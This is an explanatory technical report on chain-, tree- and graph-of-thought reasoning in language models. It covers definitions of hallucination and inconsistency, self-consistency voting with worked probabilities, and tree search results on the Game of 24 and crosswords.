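# Chain, tree and graph of thoughts: how they work and whether they reduce hallucination and inconsistency

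## What a reasoning structure is, and the two failures it is asked to fix

Chain of thought, tree of thoughts and graph of thoughts are ways of getting a large language model to work through a problem in intermediate steps instead of answering at once. In a chain, the steps follow a single line. In a tree, the line can fork, so the model tries several continuations and the poor ones are discarded. In a graph, lines can also merge, so one step can draw on several earlier ones. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and other groups added branching and merging soon after. These methods raise scores on a range of arithmetic and puzzle tasks. Whether they also make a model's answers more reliable is a separate question, which depends on whether they reduce two failures: stating falsehoods and self-contradiction.

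### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the field's standard textbook, illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The software then picks a word at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. The process repeats until the model generates a special end marker.

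The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Companies bill for a model's use by the token, so this report measures cost in tokens. The text a user sends is the prompt. The context is everything the model reads when it predicts the next token: standing instructions from whoever runs the service, earlier turns of the conversation, the user's prompt, and the part of the reply the model has already written.

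Writing out steps can help because the model's input includes what it has already written of its reply. Once it has written that 12 times 4 is 48, later tokens can build on that result, but if it has written 46, they build on the error.

A model's knowledge comes from two places. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines parametric knowledge as what training has encoded in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network. Contextual knowledge is text supplied in the prompt, such as a retrieved document. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends.

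A model's memorised facts can conflict with the text in its prompt. In the simplest case, given in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), the prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks a question about France. Some experiments have found that models keep to the memorised fact, while others, reviewed in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), found that coherent evidence in the prompt strongly influenced their answers. Augenstein's group found that doctored text swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often, which is roughly the reverse of what a user would want. So supplying a document does not guarantee that the model will answer from it. A reasoning step that the model writes from memory also enters the context and looks much like supplied text, though it adds no evidence beyond what was already in the model's weights.

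### Thoughts, and the graph they form

Researchers had used the word "thought" loosely, for a sentence in one method and a whole draft in another. In *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024) define a thought broadly as one step in solving a task, such as an equation, a plan, a paragraph or a partly sorted list. They define a reasoning topology as a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of thoughts and E is the set of dependencies between them. An edge (x, y) means thought y depends on thought x.

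We can use a chain, a tree or a graph to answer the same small question. A museum charges £12 for an adult and £5 for a child, and sells a £30 family ticket that admits two adults and two children. What is the least that two adults and three children can pay?

In a chain, the first thought might be that the family ticket admits four of the five people for £30, the second that the third child pays £5, and the third that the total is £35. Each thought follows from the one before. The answer is right, although no step compares this way of buying the tickets with any other.

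In a tree, the question leads to two branches that never meet. One starts from the family ticket and reaches £35. The other starts with £24 for the adults' single tickets and reaches £39 once the children's are added. A controller, a program outside the model that decides which thought to expand or drop, compares the two totals and returns £35.

As a graph, the same work splits into parts that recombine. Call the question q. Let a be the adults' single tickets (£24), b the children's single tickets (£15), and c the family ticket plus one child (£35). Thought d adds a and b to get £39. Thought e compares c with d and concludes that £35 is cheaper. Written out:

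V = {q, a, b, c, d, e}
E = {(q, a), (q, b), (q, c), (a, d), (b, d), (c, e), (d, e)}

Both d and e have two parents, which a tree does not allow. Combining several earlier thoughts into one is called aggregation. In this version the comparison is a thought, so the model can get it wrong, whereas in the tree ordinary code did the comparing.

A chain is a tree that never forks, and a tree is a graph whose branches never merge. Besta and colleagues count even an answer with no intermediate steps as a graph with a single node.

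### One reply or many calls

Reasoning structures differ in where the reasoning takes place as well as in shape. Besta and colleagues describe the i-th exchange with a model as follows. Software may first add material to the prompt, such as retrieved documents. The result joins the earlier context to form cᵢ, the model produces an output oᵢ = LLM(cᵢ), and that output is added to the context for the next exchange. A structure can be written within a single output oᵢ, or a controller outside the model can spread it over many outputs, choosing what goes into each context.

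A controller outside the model can leave a failed branch out of the next context, send a thought to a separate evaluator for scoring, or fetch a document between two steps. Within a single reply, an abandoned attempt normally stays in the context, where it can influence every later token. Using a controller requires more calls, though, and each call may have to process the question and the surviving thoughts again. A single reply is not necessarily cheap either, since OpenAI bills its models' hidden reasoning as output even though it doesn't appear in the answer.

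The shape of a reasoning structure does not determine whether it is written in a single reply or run by a controller. For example, Besta and colleagues list a method called Algorithm of Thoughts that writes a tree search inside a single prompt. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers now train models to write chains by default. Anyone comparing a plain model with a model that uses a chain therefore needs to check whether the plain model was already writing one.

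### Hallucination: a claim that is false in a specified world

In machine translation, "hallucination" meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation, it meant anything in the summary that the document did not support, even if true. Many people now use it for any confident factual error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that each of these uses assumes a source of truth without naming it, and that naming it removes most of the confusion.

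Their definition has a few parts. The reference world W fixes what is true for the task; it might be a document, a database or the state of a computer. A view function determines how much of that world the model can see. A conflict policy P settles which source wins when sources disagree. Given an input x, a truth function T then marks each claim c in the model's output as true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if at least one of its claims comes out false:

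there is a claim c in the output such that T(x, c) = false, given W and P.

Suppose a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami. The reference world is the official record, which names Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination. It is still a hallucination if the model had no document to consult, because the reference world can include facts the model can't see.

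Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on what it is checked against. Given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a model might reply that Holmes is fictional and has no address. That reply is true in the real world but contradicts the passage. Anyone who reports that a method "cuts hallucination by 40%" should therefore say what the model's answers were checked against.

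The definition is deliberately narrow. An agent that reads a web page correctly and then chooses a bad plan has made a planning error, not a hallucination, and a claim that nobody can check counts as unknown. One weakness is that open questions have no complete reference world, so an evaluator must use a bounded substitute, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. This at least lets two people test the same thing. The same group's benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), avoids the problem by using artificial worlds in which a program has access to every fact. More thinking effort seldom brought consistent improvement there.

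Some researchers draw this boundary differently and see hallucination mainly as misplaced confidence, in which models guess because their training rewarded a guess over "I don't know". That may well explain why many false claims appear, but it does not change which claims are false. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also counts logical inconsistency as hallucination, along with true statements that a model reaches by flawed reasoning. That definition is too broad for judging reasoning structures, because a method might remove contradictions without reducing false claims, and a single label would hide the difference.

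### Three kinds of logical inconsistency

A single answer can contradict itself. A model asked about the museum might write that the family ticket covers all three children, then two lines later add £5 for a child the ticket does not cover. A reader can spot this contradiction without checking an outside source.

A model can also contradict itself across separate answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which LLaMa-2 70b, an older model from Meta, answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and "true" again when asked whether it is not. One possible cause is that training text can leave conflicting versions of a fact in the model's weights, and different wordings of a question can bring out different versions.

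Finally, the written steps can disagree with the conclusion. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models truth tables for logical operators, some under invented names, and asked them to evaluate long expressions. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, got 31 of 450 seven-operation expressions wrong, although its written steps were correct in all 31. A program that checked the errors from a second run found the same mismatch every time, with the last step computing "True" and the model then declaring "False". When the researchers pasted the 31 chains into fresh conversations and asked what the final step had computed, the same model gave the correct value every time.

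### One failure without the other

An answer can be consistent and still false. If a model answers "Murakami" however the Nobel question is phrased, and its steps all lead to that answer, it never contradicts itself, so comparing its answers with one another would not reveal the error.

The reverse also happens, as Gu and Chen (2026) showed in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They tested 350 logic questions, each in five forms, with changes such as adding a double negation or reversing an if-then statement. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five forms right for only 60.3%. So for at least 38.6% of the questions, the model answered the original correctly and then gave an incompatible answer to some reworded version. The all-five measure also counts a model as inconsistent when it is wrong in the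 same way on every form and never contradicts itself, but this could apply to at most 1.1% of the questions here.

Asking for a chain of thought moved the figure only from 60.3% to 61.7%, which is within the noise. Increasing the model's built-in reasoning raised it to 85.4%, but the larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% either way. So more steps can reduce contradiction, but they don't always do so.

A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. They sorted such cases into six groups, including solutions that generalised from a few examples, divided without checking for zero, or jumped to the correct answer from steps that did not lead there. They call these jumps "miracle steps" and suspect that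 the model is recalling the answer from memory. When they made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution.

Larger models did this too. On a set of 32 hard questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers rested on unsound reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers picked those questions because a small model reached the right answers only through bad arguments, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of three small models' correct answers on more typical tasks. The exact figure depends on the study's pass mark. The problem was worst on HotpotQA, a test that relies on factual knowledge.

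Bad arguments and contradictions overlap but are not the same. Crossing out the sixes is an invalid step, but the working doesn't contradict the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases where it does, because the model writes down a wrong intermediate value, corrects the error outside the text, and still gives the right answer. Anyone who relies on the working, for example by reusing an intermediate value, will repeat the mistake.

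### What would count as a fix

Higher scores on puzzles are weak evidence that a method reduces hallucination or inconsistency. Besta and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the branching and merging methods were still limited to simple tasks such as the Game of 24, in which the solver must reach 24 from four given numbers. Because the prompt contains everything the solver needs, a method can become excellent at this game without making fewer false claims about the world. Scoring only the final answer also misses any contradictions in the steps leading to it.

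The better test directly counts false claims against a named reference world and contradictions within an answer, between answers, or between the reasoning steps and the conclusion. It also holds the token budget fixed, counting every call and all hidden reasoning. If a tree uses ten times as many tokens as a chain, it should be compared with ten chains. The test also has to record how many questions the model answered, because a model can reduce its false claims just by making fewer claims.

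## Writing out one chain of steps, and voting over several

The simplest reasoning structure is a single chain of steps, and a prompt alone can produce one. An ordinary "few-shot" prompt gives the model a few questions with their answers, then a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working between each example question and its answer. One test question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The team wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests.

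Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin, and the model continued from there. They then sent the question and the steps back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the number. This "zero-shot" version takes two calls to the model but needs no preparation for a new task.

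Both procedures have the same form. Write x for the question and its prompt, z for the steps and y for the answer:

z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

The model first generates a chain of steps from the question, then generates an answer from the question and the steps. Both teams used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each question gets one fixed chain.

### What the first chains got right and wrong

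In 2022, worked examples raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. On the same test, Kojima and colleagues' single sentence raised the score of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, from 10.4% to 40.7%, while using eight worked examples instead raised it to 48.7%. The wording of the sentence affected the score. On an easier arithmetic set, the model scored 17.7% with no added phrase, 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel."

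Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models. An 8-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues describe the chains from such models as fluent but illogical. Adding "Let's think step by step" also did not help on commonsense questions, with text-davinci-002 dropping from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps help, using the largest LaMDA model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K without a chain and 14.3% with one. They replaced the steps with a row of dots to test whether the gain came from extra computation alone, and the model scored 6.4%. They then put the chain after the answer to test whether it only helped the model recall relevant knowledge, and the model scored 6.1%. Neither score beat the 6.5% baseline, so the model seems to have needed to write out the intermediate results before it answered.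 This gives more reason to expect chains to help with calculation than with recalling facts.

They then read 50 of this model's wrong chains and sorted them by what it would take to repair them. In 8%, the only fault was arithmetic that a calculator would have fixed. Another 16% had the right words but a wrong number in an equation, such as multiplying hourly pay by hours when the problem called for weeks. A further 22% lacked one step. The remaining 54% needed substantial rewriting, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question. In 8 of those 27 chains, some statements did not follow from earlier ones or contradicted basic facts. Of 50 chains with correct answers, at most two reached them by luck. The researchers warned that luck would play a bigger part in multiple-choice tests, where faulty reasoning can easily lead to the right option.

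### Sampling several chains and voting

A single greedy chain can go wrong through one unlucky step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed drawing several chains and keeping the most common answer. Their software prompts the model as before but samples the tokens at random, so the chains differ. It extracts the final answer from each of the m chains, throws the steps away, and counts:

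ŷ = argmax over y of Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y], for i = 1 to m

The term 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if chain i ended in answer y and 0 otherwise, so the formula returns the answer with the most votes. Voting over 40 chains raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that chain did no better than a plain count.

Voting can correct the final answer while the chains behind it still contain false claims, because it compares only the final answers. In one example from that work, the question was whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. Greedy decoding produced the false claim that it was. A sampled chain gave populations of about 88,000 for Albany, Georgia and about 95,000 for Albany, New York, and reached the correct answer, no. Wang and colleagues concede that these figures were not quite right.

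### Working the vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent chains has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or five chains are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which chains are right. At 40% per chain, the same sum gives about 0.32. Voting moves the result away from 50% in whichever direction it already leaned, and more chains push it further:

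| Chance that one chain is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| 90% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even if each chain is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a 30% chance of a correct answer per chain can be enough if the wrong answers are scattered. For example, if three chains in ten give the correct answer, 25, it wins when the other seven all give different numbers but loses when four of them agree on 40. The guide also claims that accuracy only rises as chains are added. This is true when the right answer is the model's most common one, but when it isn't, adding chains makes a wrong answer more likely to win.

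### When the chains share a mistake

In the table, every chain has the same chance of being right, but in practice that chance depends on the question. Suppose a model averages 60% on a two-answer test. If it has a 60% chance on every question, voting over five chains raises its score to 68%. If it always gets six questions in ten right and the other four wrong, voting over any number of chains leaves its score at 60%. Questions on which the model has a false memory are among those four. The model that always answers "Murakami" to the Nobel question may reach that answer by forty different routes, and "Murakami" will get all forty votes, because every chain draws only on what the model has stored.

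In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the effect of voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. He took 64 samples per question from two small models. Voting raised average accuracy a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average still rose because a few questions gained as much as 70 percentage points, which outweighed the many losses.

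In Bahuguna's tests, agreement between samples was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Wang and colleagues found that agreement between chains correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. But on the science questions where Bahuguna's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both are small models and most of the questions were too hard for them, so these figures shouldn't be applied to strong models. They do show that a large majority isn't enough by itself to indicate that an answer is right.

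Models that reason before answering have a similar problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which kept the weights identical. He drew eight answers per question on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. That rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, and for the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of questions with fewer than half the answers right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, a vote over eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with reasoning on or off.

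Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat an unweighted count.

### Answers that software can match

Voting also requires a program to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and option letters, but names need some cleaning so that "Fosse" and "Jon Fosse" count as one answer. Two biographies of Fosse may share twenty claims and differ on three, which leaves no obvious way to choose a winner. Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, and suggested that longer text would need some measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Using another model to make that comparison introduces that model's errors.

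### What "think step by step" adds now

The instruction to write out steps became well known through its use with models that tended to answer immediately. Developers now train models to write steps by default, so models often do this without the instruction.

In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the GPQA Diamond questions, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, the step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy in the five models without built-in reasoning, with the largest gains for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5%) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (11.7%). This comparison overstates the benefit, because the direct-answer prompt forbids any working, while many of the models write a short chain by default. Among the models with built-in reasoning,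 OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%, and replies took 20 to 80% longer.

Running each question 25 times also revealed a drop in consistency that an average would hide. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was instructed to write out its steps, the share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%. Writing out steps helped on some hard questions but introduced occasional errors on easy ones. Someone who needs the same right answer every time may prefer a direct reply, at least on questions the model already answers well.

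Newer work by Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, separates the instruction from the worked examples. They ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K:

| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with worked examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
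| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

Llama, the general-purpose model, still needed the prompting. In one case it opened with a wrong answer, reached the right number in its working, and then returned to the wrong answer. The other two models already wrote good steps, and examples written by other people made them depart from their own style. The models are small and date from 2024, but the result matters for claims about newer methods, because a tree or graph that beats a few-shot chain may only have beaten a baseline weakened by its examples.

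The benefit depends on the kind of task as much as on the model. The meta-analysis *To CoT or not to CoT?* covered more than 100 papers and added tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chains helped mainly with maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, they made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. The instruction to write out steps therefore helps little on any model when a question depends on recalling a fact, and current reasoning models seldom need it for other questions.

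### One chain, or a vote

One chain is enough when the model nearly always gets this kind of question right, or when the answer is open-ended text. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that using 20 chains raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on the factual test HotpotQA by 0.4 points, for about 20 times the tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.2% on MATH-500 with three chains, and twelve more added another 0.4 points. The study was small and used a second model to pick the winning answer instead of counting votes, but the increase in tokens is typical, since each extra vote requires roughly one more full chain. The chains can run in parallel, so voting need not take much longer.

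Voting is worth the extra computation when the answer is short and checkable, a single chain fails fairly often, and the failures differ from one another. Running a few dozen questions with known answers several times each can show whether voting helps. The results should be checked question by question, since an average can hide the questions on which voting does worse. Wang and colleagues advise starting with five or ten chains. Trying a better model first is also worthwhile. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a vote over 16 answers from a weaker model and let eight answers from a stronger model overrule it when enough of the eight agreed. With the weakest of their three models as the base, this scored lower than a vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone.

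Their main result is an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that only picks among finished chains. Across 150 competition problems and three open reasoning models, a vote over 16 chains was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time.

Some of those failed chains may have contained correct steps. One chain can set a problem up correctly and then make an arithmetic error, while another does the arithmetic correctly from a wrong setup. Both produce wrong votes, because the chains are generated separately and nothing combines their correct parts. A chain that goes wrong at its second step also usually continues to the end, and the user pays for every token.

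## Building a tree of thoughts: propose, score, prune and backtrack

The tree-of-thoughts method scores the work at every step instead of waiting for a finished chain. A controller prompts the model for several possible next steps, gets a score for each, and continues only from the promising ones. Two versions appeared independently in May 2023. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) drew on research from the 1950s onward in which Allen Newell and colleagues described human problem-solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) used a tree to solve Sudoku puzzles.

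Each node in Yao's tree is a state s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], which contains the question x and the thoughts leading to that node. The controller can send any state to the model as a fresh prompt, without the failed branches.

### Four choices

Building a tree requires deciding how big a thought should be. Yao and colleagues used one equation for an arithmetic puzzle, one word for a crossword and a short plan for a piece of writing. They suggest making a thought small enough for the model to produce several good and different candidates, but big enough to judge. A whole book is too long to generate coherently in one go, and a single token is too short to show whether a solution is on course.

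The next choice is how to generate k candidates from a state. The controller can sample them independently, so that no candidate depends on the others:

z⁽ʲ⁾ ~ p(zᵢ₊₁ | s), for j = 1 to k

Or it can ask the model to propose them all as a list in one reply:

[z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾] ~ p(· | s)

Yao and colleagues recommend sampling long thoughts, such as plans, independently, because two sampled paragraphs are rarely the same. For short thoughts, such as equations, they recommend having the model propose several in one list. Independent samples would keep repeating the same equation, but when the model writes a list, the earlier entries are in its context, which helps it avoid repeats.

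Sampling may give less variety than this advice assumes. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B write eight branches for each creative-writing prompt, then counted how many were really different. The average was 1.97 at a low randomness setting and 2.78 at a high one. When a controller picked a different approach for each branch and wrote the branch's opening words to match, the averages rose to 4.24 and 4.94.

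The evaluator scores states. In older search programs it was a set of hand-written rules, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or a trained scorer, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Yao and colleagues used the language model itself. With a "value" prompt, the model rates one state with a number or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It bases the rating on a few quick continuations and rough common sense, for example that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. With a "vote" prompt, the model compares several states and picks the most promising, which suits qualities that are hard to score in isolation, such as the coherence of a passage. The controller can repeat either prompt and add up the results. How far to trust a model's scores for its own work is a large question, but Yao and colleagues needed them to be only roughly right.

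The last choice is the order of search, and they tried two.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search moves all its branches forward together. It has three settings: k candidates per state, b states to keep, and T steps.

1. Start with one state, which contains only the question.
2. Generate up to k next thoughts for every state in the current set, and add each one to its state.
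3. Score all the new states.
4. Keep the b states with the highest scores and delete the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been T rounds, then have the model write an answer from the best surviving state.

If S′ₜ is the set of new states at step t and V(s) is the score of state s, step 4 chooses

Sₜ = argmax over S ⊂ S′ₜ with |S| = b of Σ V(s), summed over s in S

This procedure prunes but does not backtrack, because it never restores a deleted state. If the evaluator gives the only good state a low score, the search can no longer reach the solution.

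Depth-first search follows one branch at a time and can backtrack. It drops branches that score below a threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of them.

1. Generate up to k next thoughts from the current state and sort them, most promising first.
2. Score the first. If it beats the threshold, move to it and return to step 1.
3. If it doesn't, drop it, along with everything that could have grown from it, and try the next.
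4. When no candidates are left, go back to the parent state and try its next candidate.
5. On passing the step limit T, record an answer.

Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for tasks whose trees were at most three steps deep, and depth-first search for crosswords, which took five to ten steps.

Long's Sudoku solver also backtracks, but as Besta and colleagues point out, it uses a separate checker, whereas Yao's trees use the model itself to evaluate steps. GPT-3.5 fills in a few cells, and ordinary code tests the board against the rules. The controller returns to the previous board if the new one breaks a rule, or once it has tried more than five continuations from the same board. Long tested ten puzzles at each of three sizes, with no digit repeated in any row or column. The tree solved all ten 3×3 puzzles, nine 4×4 and eight 5×5. The best prompts with worked examples solved nine,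 five and five. The tree had up to 100 rounds per puzzle and a checker that made no mistakes, so these results don't separate the benefit of branching from that of extra attempts and an exact checker. Long suspected that the tree failed on some puzzles because the controller's simple rules gave it no way to determine whether a partly filled board could still be completed.

### Three levels of the Game of 24

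In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers, each used once, with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. Yao and colleagues split it into three thoughts, each an equation that replaces two of the numbers with one, so that a single number is left after the third. The model proposes equations and labels each resulting state three times, and the controller keeps the five best states. A port of their code on Wolfram Cloud gives 20 points for "sure", 1 for "maybe" (which the prompt calls "likely") and 0.1 for "impossible", then adds up the points from the three labels.

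With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first level could look like this:

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Three labels | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | keep |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | keep |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure, sure, maybe | 41 | keep |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | keep |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | keep |
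| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2.1 | prune |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.3 | prune |
| 4 × 13 = 52 | 9, 10, 52 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.3 | prune |

Yao and colleagues illustrate the evaluator with 10, 13, 13. The model calculates (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, then labels the numbers too big. They can't make 24, but two calculations don't prove that. Of the two states labelled "maybe" three times, one (4, 13, 19) can still reach 24, as (19 − 13) × 4, but the other (5, 10, 13) can't. Keeping both uses some tokens but avoids discarding a state that leads to a solution.

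At the second level the model proposes steps from each of the five survivors. If each yields eight proposals, there are 40 new states and 120 labels to generate. Four of the new states have the same two numbers left, 4 and 6:

- from 4, 4, 10, by 10 − 4 = 6
- from 6, 9, 13, by 13 − 9 = 4
- from 3, 4, 9, by 9 − 3 = 6
- from 4, 13, 19, by 19 − 13 = 6

The evaluator should label all four copies of 4 and 6 "sure". Another proposal, 13 − 6 = 7, leaves 7 and 9, which can't make 24 and should be labeled "impossible". The controller always keeps five candidates, so it also keeps one of the pairs that can't make 24. It extends the four copies of 4 and 6 separately because branches of a tree never merge.

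At the third level, the model proposes 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 × 6 = 24, among others, and the evaluator selects the step that gives 24. In a final call, the model writes the successful steps as a single expression, such as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

This game was easier for the model than the ones in the actual test, because the evaluator's prompt on Wolfram Cloud includes 4, 4, 10 as a worked example labeled "sure".

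### What GPT-4 scored in 2023

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 sorted by how long people take to solve them.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain | 4.0% |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| One answer, revised up to 10 times when wrong | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
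| Tree keeping 1 state per step | 45% |
| Tree keeping 5 states per step | 74% |

About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation. In the worked game, a chain that opens with 4 + 9 is left with 10, 13 and 13, which no later steps can turn into a solution. Voting barely improves the results, because most of the votes come from chains that failed at the first equation.

The comparison of 74% with 4% made the method famous, but the "best of 100" score of 49% is a more useful baseline. It counts a game as solved if any of 100 chains is right. That normally requires knowing the answer, but in this game a line of code can check whether an expression equals 24, so anyone could run 100 chains and keep one that works. A tree needs a breadth of more than 1 to beat that score. With a breadth of 5 it did so while writing about 5,500 tokens per game, against 6,700 for the 100 chains.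 However, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that running the tree costs about 100 times as much as getting a single answer by ordinary prompting.

The 74% figure is also uncertain by several points because it comes from one run of 100 games. On its software page, PyPI's *tree of thoughts llm*, the team reports 69% for a later run and attributes the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output.

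The team also swapped models to see whether proposing or scoring mattered more. With GPT-3.5 doing both, the tree solved 19% of games. It solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 scored them, and 31% when the roles were reversed. In this game, then, better proposals helped more than better scoring, and using GPT-3.5 as the scorer lowered the success rate by only ten points compared with using GPT-4 for both.

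A short program can solve the Game of 24 without a language model. There are at most 36 possible first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps, so the program can try all 3,888 sequences in a moment. The result is evidence that search helps a model when early choices are hard to undo and partial answers are easy to judge, but many questions people ask models have neither property.

### Crosswords, and the word "agend"

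Yao and colleagues used depth-first search on twenty 5×5 crosswords. After each new word, the controller rewrites the remaining clues to show which letters are already fixed. It then prompts the model five times for the next word to fill in and its confidence in that word, and combines the results into a ranked list. The evaluator checks whether each remaining clue can still be filled. If it labels any "impossible", the controller drops the branch and backtracks. After at most 100 steps, the controller returns the deepest board it reached.

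They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Method | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree | 60% | 20% |
| Tree, with the best board picked using the answer key | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree without pruning | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 20% | 5% |

Backtracking made the biggest difference. Without it, the model kept filling in the most promising clue and could overwrite earlier words, but it got only a few more words right than a single chain. The answer-key row shows that the search reached the solution to seven puzzles but returned it for only four.

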